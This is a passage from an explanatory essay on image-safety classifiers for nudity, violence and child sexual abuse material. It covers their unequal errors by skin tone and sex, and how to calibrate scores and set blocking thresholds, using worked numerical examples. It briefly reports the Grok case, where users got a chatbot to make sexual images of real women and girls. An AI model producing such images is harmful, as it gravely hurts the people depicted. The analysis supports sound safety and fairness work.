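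P(treated as a child) = Φ((c − a − b) / 3)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The next table uses these invented numbers with two different cut-offs.

| | Cut-off 18: no bias | Cut-off 18: guessed 2 years too old | Cut-off 21: no bias | Cut-off 21: guessed 2 years too old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16, treated as a child | 75% | 50% | 95% | 84% |
| Aged 20, treated as a child | 25% | 9% | 63% | 37% |

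With a cut-off of 18, the filter misses half of the 16-year-olds in the group whose ages it overestimates, compared with a quarter of the others. The same bias makes the filter less likely to mistake adults in that group for children. A group could therefore look well treated in a study of false alarms alone, even though the filter protects its teenagers less well.

Raising the cut-off to 21 catches far more of the 16-year-olds in both groups, but the gap between the groups remains, and most 20-year-olds in the unbiased group are now classified as children. OpenAI made roughly the same trade-off by having its classifier treat doubtful cases as "child".

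The model needs a true age, but a generated person has only an apparent one. Viewers often disagree about apparent age, as annotators did with the web photographs labelled for Garcia and colleagues. There may be no right answer for a generated picture of someone who could be 16 or 22, so a provider has to set a policy for such pictures before anyone can count the errors.

Missing even a small share of children can matter in a large dataset. Some developers try to remove every picture of a child from a generator's training data, so that the generator can't combine what it learned about children with what it learned about sexual content. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) reports that current detection methods can't find all the children in a dataset. For example, a filter with 97% recall would miss 30,000 of a million pictures of children.

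To test the consequences without breaking the law, the researchers used a harmless stand-in, a picture of a child wearing glasses. When filtering left only a small percentage of the children in the training data, some prompting strategies still produced that picture with only a few more attempts than an unfiltered generator needed. Fine-tuning the filtered generator on pictures of children reduced the extra attempts further. This is evidence about pictures of children in general rather than abuse images, but it suggests that a provider that filters its training data still needs to check finished images.

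### Praise, criticism and missing comparisons

The published response to OpenAI's card has been mostly favourable. Rodriguez and colleagues call it a real advance for child safety, because an organisation that knows where a classifier is weak can adjust its threshold and send more of the doubtful images to human reviewers. ROOST praises OpenAI for disclosing the classifier's weaknesses. The two assessments are not independent, because Camille François, one of Rodriguez's co-authors, is ROOST's founding president.

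Rodriguez and colleagues approve of the card, but say the lower recall it reports for images tagged Black raises serious concerns about unequal protection, and that OpenAI should investigate the causes and show improvement. They also criticise the racial categories and argue that the problem extends beyond OpenAI, because the company depends on data that other organisations collect.

Nobody outside the companies that make other classifiers can tell whether those would do better than OpenAI's, because nobody has publicly tested them in this way. Rodriguez and colleagues think it reasonable to expect similar gaps, since researchers have found unequal error rates in text moderation and in other image filters. That seems likely, but it is a guess. A buyer who rejected OpenAI's classifier because of its published gap, and chose one with no published figures, might end up with a larger gap and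 no way of knowing.

Seven months earlier, François and colleagues had described what discourages vendors from publishing error rates. There are few vendors and few buyers, and switching products is expensive, so a vendor gains little by publishing. The first to do so also reveals its weaknesses without rivals' figures for comparison. Some people also worry that abusers could use the information to avoid detection. François and colleagues reply that abusers look for weaknesses anyway, and that a service should have several safeguards so that getting past one isn't enough.

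Keeping the figures secret also hinders child-safety work. According to François and colleagues, organisations routinely give up on child-safety tools because they can't work out how well the tools perform, and a lack of technical information has halted some child-safety programmes in the EU.

OpenAI has taken the risk of reporting first, and its card calls for shared, independent tests of CSAM classifiers. ROOST has begun its own research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, into how accurate these tools are. A fair comparison would require all vendors to run their classifiers on the same images and report misses and false alarms for the same groups. Otherwise, a vendor with easier test images could report a smaller gap than OpenAI's without protecting Black children any better.

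## Why do errors differ between groups of people?

Leu and colleagues found that three classifiers flagged harmless photographs of lighter-skinned people more often. OpenAI's CSAM classifier missed more of the abuse images tagged Black. Both results could have the same cause. A classifier that gives lower scores to pictures of darker-skinned people, whatever the pictures show, will wrongly flag fewer of the harmless ones and miss more of the unsafe ones.

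Possible reasons the scores differ include how software recognises skin, which people appear in training images, the associations CLIP learned from web captions, and rules that define nudity differently for women and men. Some apparent differences may also come from the image generator rather than the classifier.

### How a shift in scores changes both errors

Suppose the scores of harmless images follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of 0, and the scores of unsafe images follow one with a mean of 2.5. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier flags any image that scores above 1.5. Then

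false positive rate = 1 − Φ(1.5 − 0) = 6.7%

false negative rate = Φ(1.5 − 2.5) = 15.9%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now lower every score of one group by 0.5 and leave the threshold where it is.

| | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| Every score 0.5 lower | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| Same means, standard deviation 1.5 | 15.9% | 25.2% |

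The last row shows a different problem. If a classifier has learned from very few pictures of a group, its scores for that group may be less consistent, which raises both error rates. Either problem can cause a high miss rate, but the false positive rate helps to tell them apart, because it falls when scores shift down and rises when they spread out.

The published rates give a rough idea of how large the shifts would have to be. If scores are approximately normally distributed, the skin-tone gaps in the audit correspond to shifts of about 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations, depending on the classifier and the photographs. The gaps that Rodriguez and colleagues report from OpenAI's test correspond to shifts of about 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations.

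This is only a possible explanation, since the two findings come from different classifiers with different tasks.

### Detecting nudity by skin colour

Older nudity detectors are an example of how such a shift can arise. They flagged an image if skin filled too much of it. According to Riccio and colleagues, developers used several statistical methods to recognise skin, often after converting the image to a colour system such as HSV or YCbCr. These systems separate brightness from colour, which should make skin easier to recognise in different light.

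In YCbCr, Y is brightness, and Cb and Cr describe colour. A pixel's Cr value comes from its red, green and blue values:

Cr = 128 + 0.5R − 0.419G − 0.081B

A simple detector might count a pixel as skin if Cr is between 133 and 173 and Cb is between 77 and 127. All of the example pixels below meet the Cb condition, so whether each one counts as skin depends only on Cr.

| Pixel | Red, green, blue | Cr | Counted as skin? |
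|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 224, 172, 144 | 156 | Yes |
| Darker skin | 90, 60, 45 | 144 | Yes |
| Lighter skin, a quarter of the values | 56, 43, 36 | 135 | Yes |
| Darker skin, a quarter of the values | 23, 15, 11 | 132 | No |
| Sand | 194, 178, 128 | 140 | Yes |

The conversion doesn't completely remove the effect of brightness. When all three colour values fall, Cr moves towards 128, the value for grey. The darker skin in this example starts closer to 128, so it drops out of the range sooner. Sand also counts as skin, even though the picture contains no people.

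Missed skin pixels lower a picture's score. Suppose bare skin fills 40% of a picture and the detector flags anything above 30%. If it detects 95% of the skin pixels on a lighter-skinned person, it measures 38% and flags the picture. If it detects only 70% of them on a darker-skinned person, it measures 28% and lets the picture through. Missing more skin pixels on darker-skinned people therefore makes the filter miss more pornographic pictures of them, but also wrongly flag fewer harmless ones, such as pictures of swimmers.

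Modern classifiers don't use fixed colour ranges, so they don't necessarily have this fault. A neural network can still learn to rely on skin colour if that helps it separate the training images.

### Measured differences by skin tone

In other tasks, modern networks can perform differently across skin tones. *TrustSkin* (Cabanas, Pedro and Mery, 2025) used a large collection of face images to test a model that recognises facial expressions. Only about 2% of the faces had dark skin, and recall differed by up to 11 percentage points between skin-tone groups.

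The size of such a gap depends on how researchers measure skin tone. A common measure is the individual typology angle:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180 / π

L* is the lightness of the skin in the image and b* is how yellow it is. A higher angle means lighter skin. If b* is 18 and L* is 65, the angle is about 40°. If dimmer light lowers L* to 55, the same person's angle is about 16°, which is usually classed as "tan" rather than "intermediate".

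Lighting may cause a study using ITA to put some lighter-skinned people in a darker group, which can hide a real difference between the groups. Cabanas and colleagues found that a measure based on hue and lightness grouped people more consistently, and they warn that studies using ITA may overlook disparities that affect darker-skinned people.

Poor lighting may explain some gaps between groups, but it doesn't explain all of them. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested how well software for cars detects people in photographs. In well-lit scenes, the software detected people with lighter skin better than people with darker skin, but in dim scenes it detected both groups about equally well. If poor lighting caused the gap, we would expect the opposite. The result is tentative because the photographs included relatively few people with darker skin and one of the two overall measures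 showed no significant gap.

Segmentation software, which marks the pixels in a particular part of a picture, is closer to the old skin detectors. *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2026) studied software that outlines lesions on medical images. The study treated skin colour as a continuous range, whereas earlier work had sorted people into a few groups. It found only one previous evaluation of bias in lesion segmentation models and described comprehensive research as scarce. Outlining lesions is a different task from finding bare skin, and direct tests of bare-skin detection by skin tone seem to be even rarer.

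This gap in the research affects studies of generated images too. *Bias at the End of the Score* used segmentation to calculate how much of a generated person is bare skin:

skin exposure = body skin / (body skin + face + clothing + hair)

Suppose body skin makes up 40% of the visible person. If the software labels a quarter of that skin as clothing, measured exposure falls to 30%. If this error were more common with darker skin, the measure would understate exposure for darker-skinned people, just as the old detectors did.

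### Who appears in the training images

A classifier can learn to associate a group with unsafe content if the group is much more common among the unsafe training images than among the harmless ones. Several large collections of ordinary photographs contain more men than women. Leu and colleagues report ratios of 1.64 to 1 in GCC and 2.22 to 1 in MSCOCO.

If the harmless half of a training set comes from a collection like GCC, about 38% of its images will show women. If 80% of the images in the unsafe half show women, then 68% of the training images of women are unsafe, compared with 24% of those of men. A woman's face would then help the classifier predict the training labels, even though it doesn't show whether she is nude. This could explain why the heat maps for LAION's classifier so often centred on faces.

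It's hard to check whether this happened, because the developers have published little about their training data. LAION trained its classifier on about 242,000 images from LAION-5B, its dataset of web images, but hasn't explained how it chose them. The number of images used to train NSFW-CNN is unknown.

The output of image generators gives indirect evidence about the same kind of data. In *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, Schneider and Hagendorff (2024) requested nude, sexual and violent images from ten popular versions of Stable Diffusion, whose training images came from LAION-5B. The generators cropped 54% of the nude men at the waist, but left out or covered the genitals of only 18% of the nude women. In 12% of the images of nude men, the men had female genitals. Schneider and Hagendorff infer that the training data contained more female than male nudity.

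Of the people shown in the nude and sexual images, 7.9% were Black and 41.1% were White. If the pornography in a classifier's training set has a similar mix, the classifier may learn to recognise nudity mainly on lighter skin. It would then give images of darker-skinned people lower scores, which could explain both findings about skin colour.

Two things weaken this evidence. Only 12.4% of all the generated images showed Black people, so the shortage wasn't confined to nudity. The race labels also came from DeepFace, software that can be unreliable on generated faces. Doh and colleagues used it to identify the sex of faces that Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated from prompts with no added description, and it recognised only 32.5% of the Black women as women. It was almost always right about men. Its race labels may be more accurate, but this result is a reason to treat them with caution.

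The effect could also reverse for other kinds of unsafe content. Black people appeared in about a quarter of the images that Schneider and Hagendorff got from prompts about gang violence, twice their share overall. A violence classifier trained on pictures like these might score harmless images of Black people too high. So a provider can't assume that a group with few false alarms for nudity also has few for violence.

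A classifier can learn errors from another classifier that labelled its training images. According to Riccio and colleagues, Yahoo's classifier labelled NudeNet's early training images, so NudeNet could have learned to score women too high if Yahoo's classifier did. But this probably does not explain why NudeNet flagged women more often than men in the test on painted nudes, because the classifier based on Yahoo's flagged both about equally often. The difference may instead come from the private images that NudeNet's developers used later.

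All three classifiers wrongly flagged the same 81 WikiArt nudes, of which 75 (93%) showed at least one woman. The expected share was roughly 80%, because female nudes outnumbered male ones by about four to one in the collection. The developers trained these classifiers on different images, so the excess suggests a widespread pattern in such data. The women's poses or the painting styles could also explain some of the excess.

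### What CLIP associates with women

Classifiers built on CLIP also inherit the associations it learned from web captions. In *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification Bias*, Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that models trained in the same way as CLIP associated pictures of women in professions such as medicine and science more closely with sexual descriptions than pictures of men in those professions. A classifier that compares an image with the word "sex" could therefore give a slightly higher score to a picture of a woman in a white coat than to one of a man in a white coat.

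Captions might also create such associations for particular groups of women. Doh and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that 20% of the captions for "Latina" in Stable Diffusion's training data included explicit terms. OpenAI trained CLIP on a different collection of web images and captions, so the percentage may be different there.

CLIP can't be the whole explanation, however. LAION's classifier and Stable Diffusion's safety checker use the same type of CLIP encoder, but have very different gaps by sex. On GCC photographs, the gap for LAION's classifier corresponds to scores about 1.6 standard deviations higher for women, compared with about 0.14 for the safety checker. The main difference is that only LAION trained its classifier on labelled images. LAION's training images or labels therefore seem more likely than CLIP to have caused most of its classifier's gap.

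NSFW-CNN, which doesn't use CLIP, also flagged women more often. Its gap corresponds to a shift of about 0.6. An association in CLIP may add to such gaps, but other training data can evidently cause them without it.

### Different rules for women and men

Before labelling any images, a developer has to decide which exposed body parts count as nudity. Leu and colleagues point out that the answer varies with culture and context. It can also depend on sex, as when a policy bans images of bare-chested women but allows images of bare-chested men. To apply such a policy, the classifier has to identify the person's sex as well as their clothing. It could wrongly block an image of a bare-chested man with long hair because it misclassified him as a woman.

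Such a rule also puts more pictures of women near the boundary. A woman in a small bikini top is close to breaking the rule, while a shirtless man doesn't break it. Even a classifier that had learned the rule well would probably raise more false alarms for women, because small mistakes are most likely to change its decision on borderline pictures.

Blocking a topless woman under this rule isn't a false positive, even if someone considers the rule unfair. Better training would make the classifier enforce the unequal rule more reliably.

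There is little direct evidence of how much these rules matter. The Guardian's experiment with a man and a bra fits the idea, but Microsoft's tool may have learned that bras often appear in sexual pictures, without any rule about women's bodies. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need the instructions the developers gave to the people who labelled the training images.

### Is the generator or the classifier responsible?

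Researchers often use NSFW classifiers to measure how far image generators sexualise women. They generate pictures of women and men, run a classifier on them and compare the shares flagged. The difficulty is that each share depends on both the pictures and the classifier's errors:

share flagged = recall × π + false positive rate × (1 − π)

where π is the share of the group's images that really are unsafe. Suppose a classifier flags 12% of generated images of women and 6% of generated images of men, and has 90% recall for both. At least three explanations fit.

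| | Images that really are unsafe | False positive rate | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 4.5% | 2.0% | 6% |
| Women, if only the generator treats them differently | 11.4% | 2.0% | 12% |
| Women, if only the classifier treats them differently | 4.5% | 8.3% | 12% |
| Women, if both do | 8.0% | 5.2% | 12% |

The flag rates alone can't show which explanation is right. If the classifier causes the gap, training the generator to produce less sexual content could leave most of it in place.

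Doh and colleagues' detector flagged generated images of women more often than images of men for both versions of Stable Diffusion that they tested. Like NSFW-CNN, it has categories for "porn", "hentai" and "sexy", and their analysis included all three. If their detector has a bias like the one the audit found in NSFW-CNN, some of the difference is measurement error. But the researchers also noticed more bare shoulders and cleavage in the images of women, so the generator probably contributed too.

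The design of *Bias at the End of the Score* removes some of this uncertainty. Its prompts put women and men in the same situations, such as riding a bike or holding a book. The researchers used reward models, which score images for qualities such as how much people are likely to prefer them, to adjust the random noise from which a generator starts, and compared the images before and after. With one reward model, PickScore, the share of images flagged as NSFW rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 points for men.

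Comparing each group with itself cancels out any constant bias in the classifier. If recall and the false positive rate stay the same,

change in share flagged = (recall − false positive rate) × change in π

Suppose the classifier has 90% recall for women and a 2% false positive rate for both sexes. If the true increase in unsafe images was the same for both, recall for men would have to be only about 34% to produce a 7-point rise for men. That is possible, particularly because the study counted even the "low" NSFW category as unsafe, and a classifier might flag mildly suggestive pictures of men less often than similar pictures of women.

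The separate measure of skin exposure makes this less likely. It rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men, close to the 2.7-fold difference in the classifier's results. PickScore therefore probably did make the pictures of women more revealing, and the classifier's bias probably accounts for a smaller part of the difference. The two measures aren't quite equivalent, though, because a sexual pose may show little skin and a picture of someone swimming may show a lot.

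Some researchers check their results with a second classifier. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) tested a way of steering generators away from unsafe images. Because the method used NudeNet both to steer the generator and to measure success, the researchers repeated the evaluation with a different nudity classifier. Some results differed between the two classifiers, but the method still performed better than the alternatives. For violence, scores from GPT-4o and Q16 had a correlation of 0.943 across various models and settings.

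Checking results with a second classifier is useful for comparing generators, but it can't rule out a bias that both classifiers share. All three classifiers in the 2024 audit flagged women more often, so a researcher who used two of them would get the same misleading result from both.

Human labels can distinguish between the explanations, because they give an estimate of π that doesn't depend on the classifier. In the example above, people would judge about 11% of the images of women unsafe if only the generator were responsible, and about 4.5% if only the classifier were. With a random sample of 500 images of women, the margin of error would be at most about 3 percentage points, small enough to tell the two rates apart.

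In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, three people rated each of 1,200 generated images on a six-point scale from safe to NSFW. For prompts with neutral descriptions, the average ratings for women and men differed by only about 0.05 points. Pictures of men from prompts with positive descriptions, such as "charming", scored about 0.6 points higher than the neutral pictures of women. This is the reverse of what we would expect if generators always sexualised women more. The study used different prompts and generators from those of Doh and colleagues, so it doesn't contradict their result.

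Human raters may also be biased, since they can see whether a picture shows a woman or a man. The raters in this study were recruited only from women and non-binary people in the UK aged 18 to 35. They agreed moderately on sexual content, at 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.77 for skin tone. Asking raters separately about visible body parts, clothing and whether the picture seems sexual would make such biases easier to find. If they reported the same clothing and pose for a woman and a man but called only the woman's picture sexual, the difference would come from their judgement rather than from the image.

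## Where should the blocking threshold be set?

A provider should block an image when the expected harm of showing it exceeds that of withholding it. If showing an unsafe image is 4 times as bad as blocking a safe one, the filter should block any image with more than a 20% chance of being unsafe. If it is 50 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 2%.

The rule needs a reliable probability for each image, which many classifiers don't supply. It also doesn't equalise errors across groups, and some ways of doing so rule out others.

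### Trading one error for the other

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error and increases the other, but doesn't make the classifier better at telling harmless images from unsafe ones. The table reuses the invented score curves from the example of shifted scores, centred on 0 for harmless images and 2.5 for unsafe ones. It assumes a million images, of which 1% are unsafe.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Unsafe images missed | Harmless images blocked | Precision |
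|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 93.3% | 15.9% | 700 | 157,100 | 5.6% |
| 1.5 | 84.1% | 6.7% | 1,600 | 66,100 | 11.3% |
| 2.0 | 69.1% | 2.3% | 3,100 | 22,500 | 23.5% |
| 2.5 | 50.0% | 0.6% | 5,000 | 6,100 | 44.9% |
| 3.0 | 30.9% | 0.1% | 6,900 | 1,300 | 69.8% |

A ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every threshold. A perfect classifier would reach the top left corner, with 100% recall and no false positives, while random guessing gives a diagonal line. In this example the curve starts steep and then flattens. Lowering the threshold from 3.0 to 2.5 raises recall by 19 percentage points and the false positive rate by half a point, while lowering it from 1.5 to 1.0 raises both by 9 points.

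The ROC curve is the same whatever the base rate, so it can make a filter look better than it will be in use. A false positive rate of 6.7% is close to the left edge of the plot, but here it means 66,100 wrongly blocked images. A precision-recall curve shows that at 84% recall, only 11% of the blocked images are unsafe. This curve changes with the base rate, so if half of all images were unsafe, 93% of the blocked images would be unsafe at the same threshold.

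A classifier whose ROC curve is above another's everywhere is the better choice at any threshold. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on how harmful it is to miss an unsafe image relative to blocking a safe one, as *Cost Curves* (2006) explains.

### Weighing the two costs

Suppose an image has probability p of being unsafe. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Then

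expected cost of blocking = (1 − p) × C_FP

expected cost of showing = p × C_FN

Blocking is cheaper when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Only the ratio of the costs matters. If C_FP is 1 and C_FN is 4, the right-hand side is 1/5, or 20%. If C_FN is 50, it is 1/51, or just under 2%. In the table above, an image with a score of 2.5 has about a 19% chance of being unsafe, and one with a score of 1.5 has just under a 2% chance. Of the five thresholds, 2.5 therefore gives the lowest total cost when C_FN is 4, and 1.5 does when C_FN is 50.

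With a 2% cut-off, about 49 of every 50 images just above it are harmless, but blocking them all still does less harm overall than letting them all through. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from inconsistent baselines. A provider might count 1 point lost when it withholds a harmless picture and 1 point gained when it shows one. Both numbers measure the same difference, whether the user gets the picture, so counting both doubles the cost of a false positive. If a miss counts as 50 points lost, this mistake would raise the cut-off from 2.0% to 3.8%.

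The choice of threshold also depends on whose interests the provider considers. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) note in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that in lending, the borrower gets most of the benefit of a loan and also bears much of the cost of a default. With generated images, however, the user may get the picture they wanted while the person depicted bears the harm. A provider that listens only to its users' complaints will probably set the threshold too high.

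### Scores that aren't probabilities

The cost rule works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that it matches the true probability that an image is unsafe. For example, 80% of the images that a calibrated classifier scores at 0.8 are unsafe.

Neural networks often fail this test. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on the same image-recognition task. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the large network was more accurate but its confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy. The paper suggests that this happens because a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still reduce its loss by becoming more confident. With the loss function described earlier, raising the score of an unsafe training image from 0.9 to 0.99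 cuts the loss from 0.11 to 0.01, even though the image was already classified correctly.

Researchers often measure the problem with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured it for nine models that moderate text. Even the best average was 11.4%, and several models gave most of their answers with over 90% confidence. On prompts designed to get around safeguards, one model had an F1 score of 92.8% and a calibration error of 34.9%. A classifier can evidently make good decisions at its default threshold and still give misleading probabilities. None of this evidence is about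 images, but ShieldGemma 2 derives its score in a similar way, from the probability of the word "yes", so it may have the same weakness.

For a provider that wants to block anything above 2%, the most dangerous errors are scores that are too low. A common remedy, according to *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024), is temperature scaling:

q = σ(z / T), where z = ln(s / (1 − s))

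Here s is the original score, q is the corrected score, and T is a number chosen to fit a set of labelled images. If T is 2, a score of 0.01 becomes 0.09. Without the correction, the image would have passed a 2% threshold, although its real chance of being unsafe was 9%.

Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so it doesn't change the ROC curve. A provider can therefore set the threshold without calibrated probabilities. It can label a sample of its own traffic, add up the errors at each threshold, weighted by the harm they do, and pick the threshold with the lowest total. Elkan recommends finding the threshold by experiment for classifiers whose scores are too extreme but usually in the right order.

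Calibration also depends on the base rate. If a classifier was calibrated on images of which a share π₁ were unsafe, and the share in real use is π₂, then

new odds = old odds × [π₂ / (1 − π₂)] / [π₁ / (1 − π₁)]

where the odds are p / (1 − p). This is equivalent to a formula that Elkan proved. For example, a score of 90% from a classifier calibrated on a half-unsafe set means only an 8.3% chance if 1% of real images are unsafe. To block everything above a true 20%, the provider would have to set the threshold on the old score at 96%. For a true 2%, it would be 67%. A threshold of 0.7, which two of the classifiers in the audit by Leu and colleagues used, therefore doesn't prove that anyone considered false alarms worse than misses.

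The correction assumes that only the proportion of unsafe images has changed, and that harmless and unsafe images each look the same as before. This is doubtful if the harmless test images were borderline ones. The provider would then need to recalibrate on its own images, and checking a 2% threshold takes many images. With 1,000 images and a true unsafe rate of 2%, the margin of error is nearly 1 percentage point either way.

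### Two classifiers for hateful images

Q16 and GPT-4V show how much the choice of costs can matter. On the hateful images in UnsafeBench, Q16 had a false positive rate of 16.6% and a false negative rate of 30.6%, compared with 42.5% and 14.4% for GPT-4V. The average cost per image is

π × false negative rate × C_FN + (1 − π) × false positive rate × C_FP

Suppose 1% of a million images are hateful. GPT-4V would miss 1,620 fewer hateful images than Q16 but block 256,410 more harmless ones. GPT-4V is therefore the better choice only if a miss is more than about 158 times as harmful as a false alarm.

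The same calculation can include two cruder policies, showing every image and showing none.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Below 24 | No filter |
| 24 to 158 | Q16 |
| 158 to 395 | GPT-4V |
| Above 395 | Block every image |

GPT-4V is the best option only for a fairly narrow range of weightings between missed hateful images and wrongly blocked harmless ones. If one missed hateful image is as bad as 500 wrongly blocked harmless ones, then on these numbers it is better to stop offering the generator.

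The break-even point depends heavily on the base rate. It is about 318 if 0.5% of images are hateful and about 14 if 10% are. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that the base rate and the costs affect the choice only through a single ratio, π × C_FN / ((1 − π) × C_FP). Halving the odds that an image is unsafe therefore has the same effect as halving the cost of a miss.

Providers should not apply these numbers directly, because the harmless images in Qu and colleagues' test set were probably harder to classify than those in ordinary traffic. If both false positive rates were a tenth as high in real use, the break-even point would fall from 158 to about 16. The set also mixes photographs with generated images and contains only 160 hateful images, about 26 of which account for GPT-4V's advantage in recall.

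Each classifier also appears at only one threshold. A developer could make Q16 stricter by having it also flag images that are almost as close to its negative prompt as to its positive one. Without Q16's full ROC curve, we can't tell whether it would raise more or fewer false alarms than GPT-4V at the same recall.

### Different harms and human review

A provider that uses a single threshold for all unsafe content treats a suggestive picture of a picnic and a sexual image of a real person as equally bad. Elkan notes that the harm from an error can differ from case to case. Approving a fraudulent card payment costs the bank the amount of the payment. If a classifier scores each harm separately, the provider can likewise set a different threshold for each. It might block mildly suggestive pictures at 20% and sexual images of people who may be real at 2%.

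The Grok scandal gives some idea of the harm such misses can do. Users posted photographs of real people, mostly women and girls, and had the chatbot undress them or put them in sexual poses, often in public replies. Three teenagers in Tennessee sued the company behind Grok over child sexual abuse images that they say a user made from pictures of them. By early March 2026, Irish police had 244 investigations into images from Grok, about half of them concerning child sexual abuse material. Wrongly blocking a user's picture seems less than a fiftieth as bad as missing images like these, though nobody can calculate an exact ratio.

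The right threshold also depends on what happens to a flagged image. If the filter wrongly withholds an image as suspected abuse, the user loses one picture, so a very low threshold makes sense. Wrongly banning the user and reporting them to the authorities is far more serious. If a wrongful report were as bad as a failure to report a real case, the cut-off for reporting would be a 50% probability that the case is real. OpenAI advises developers to have people review high-confidence or high-severity signals, and lists several responses short of a ban, such as adding friction for users who repeatedly misuse a service.

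Human review can also help in uncertain cases. Suppose a review costs C_R and always gives the right answer. It is worth paying for when both automatic decisions would cost more on average:

C_R / C_FN < p < 1 − C_R / C_FP

If a false alarm is assigned a loss of 1, a human review 0.2 and a miss 4, people should review images that have a 5% to 80% probability of being unsafe. The filter would show images below that range and block those above it. If the loss from a miss is 50, the range starts at 0.4%.

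With the score curves used above and a 1% base rate, the narrower band contains about 3% of all images and the wider one about 20%. Few providers could have people review a fifth of their images, especially when users expect a picture within seconds. Reviewers also make mistakes, and looking at abuse harms them. Each of these problems makes review less worthwhile and so narrows the band of scores that should go to reviewers.

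### When one threshold produces unequal errors

A single threshold doesn't give every group the same error rates. The scores may be wrong for some groups, as when a classifier gives lower scores to equally revealing pictures of people with darker skin. But error rates can also differ when every score is correct.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier gives each image either a 3% or a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, and the filter blocks anything above 2%. Pictures of women are more often in the 3% group, perhaps because more of them show swimwear.

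| | Images with a 3% chance | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10% | 9.7% | 77% |
| Men | 2% | 1.9% | 38% |

The filter treats equally risky pictures identically, but it is five times as likely to block a harmless picture of a woman as a harmless picture of a man. It also catches unsafe pictures of women at twice the rate it catches those of men. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality and argue that it makes unequal error rates poor evidence of discrimination.

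Other researchers consider equal error rates a reasonable demand. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined a condition called equalised odds:

P(blocked | unsafe, group A) = P(blocked | unsafe, group B)

P(blocked | harmless, group A) = P(blocked | harmless, group B)

In other words, both groups have the same recall and the same false positive rate. Hardt and colleagues also proposed a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which covers only the people who deserve the better outcome. If the better outcome is having a harmless picture shown, equal opportunity requires only equal false positive rates. A provider more worried about people depicted in abusive images might choose equal recall instead.

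### Fairness conditions that conflict

Even someone who wants equal treatment has to decide what should be equal. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied this problem in a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its developer replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both could be true, because

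false positive rate = π / (1 − π) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

If two groups have the same precision but different base rates π, they can't have both the same recall and the same false positive rate. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

Generated images probably have the same problem, because unsafe images seem to be more common among those of women. In the earlier example with base rates of 0.9% for women and 0.1% for men, equal error rates gave a precision of 29% for women and 4% for men. Raising precision for men to 29% without changing recall would require cutting the false positive rate for men from 2% to 0.22%. The filter would then be nine times as likely to block a harmless image of a woman as one of a man.

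Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- scores are calibrated within each group
- harmless cases have the same average score in both groups
- unsafe cases have the same average score in both groups

All three can hold only if the classifier predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. To see why, let x be the average score of harmless images and y that of unsafe ones. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

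π × y + (1 − π) × x = π, or π / (1 − π) = x / (1 − y)

If x and y are the same for both groups, then π must be too, unless prediction is perfect (x = 0 and y = 1). Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conditions can't all hold even approximately unless prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. A better classifier therefore eases the conflict, but no choice of threshold can remove it.

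Calibration alone guarantees little. A classifier that gave every picture of a woman a score of 0.9% and every picture of a man 0.1% would be calibrated in this example, even though it ignored everything else in the picture.

### Should each group have its own threshold?

The case for group-specific thresholds is strongest when a classifier's scores are shifted for one group. In the earlier example, where every score for one group was 0.5 lower, reducing that group's threshold from 1.5 to 1.0 restores both original error rates. Equally risky images then get the same decision, so the group-specific thresholds are equivalent to a single threshold on the corrected probability.

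Separate thresholds work less well if a group's scores are more spread out, because the classifier is then worse at telling its harmless and unsafe images apart. In the earlier example where one group's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, a 6.7% false positive rate allows a recall of only 57% for that group, compared with 84% for the other. Equalised odds at that false positive rate would require lowering the other group's recall to 57%, so the filter would miss more of its unsafe images without catching any more of the first group's. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because poor performance on any group then hurts the provider and gives it a reason to improve the classifier, but that does little for the people in the images that the filter deliberately lets through.

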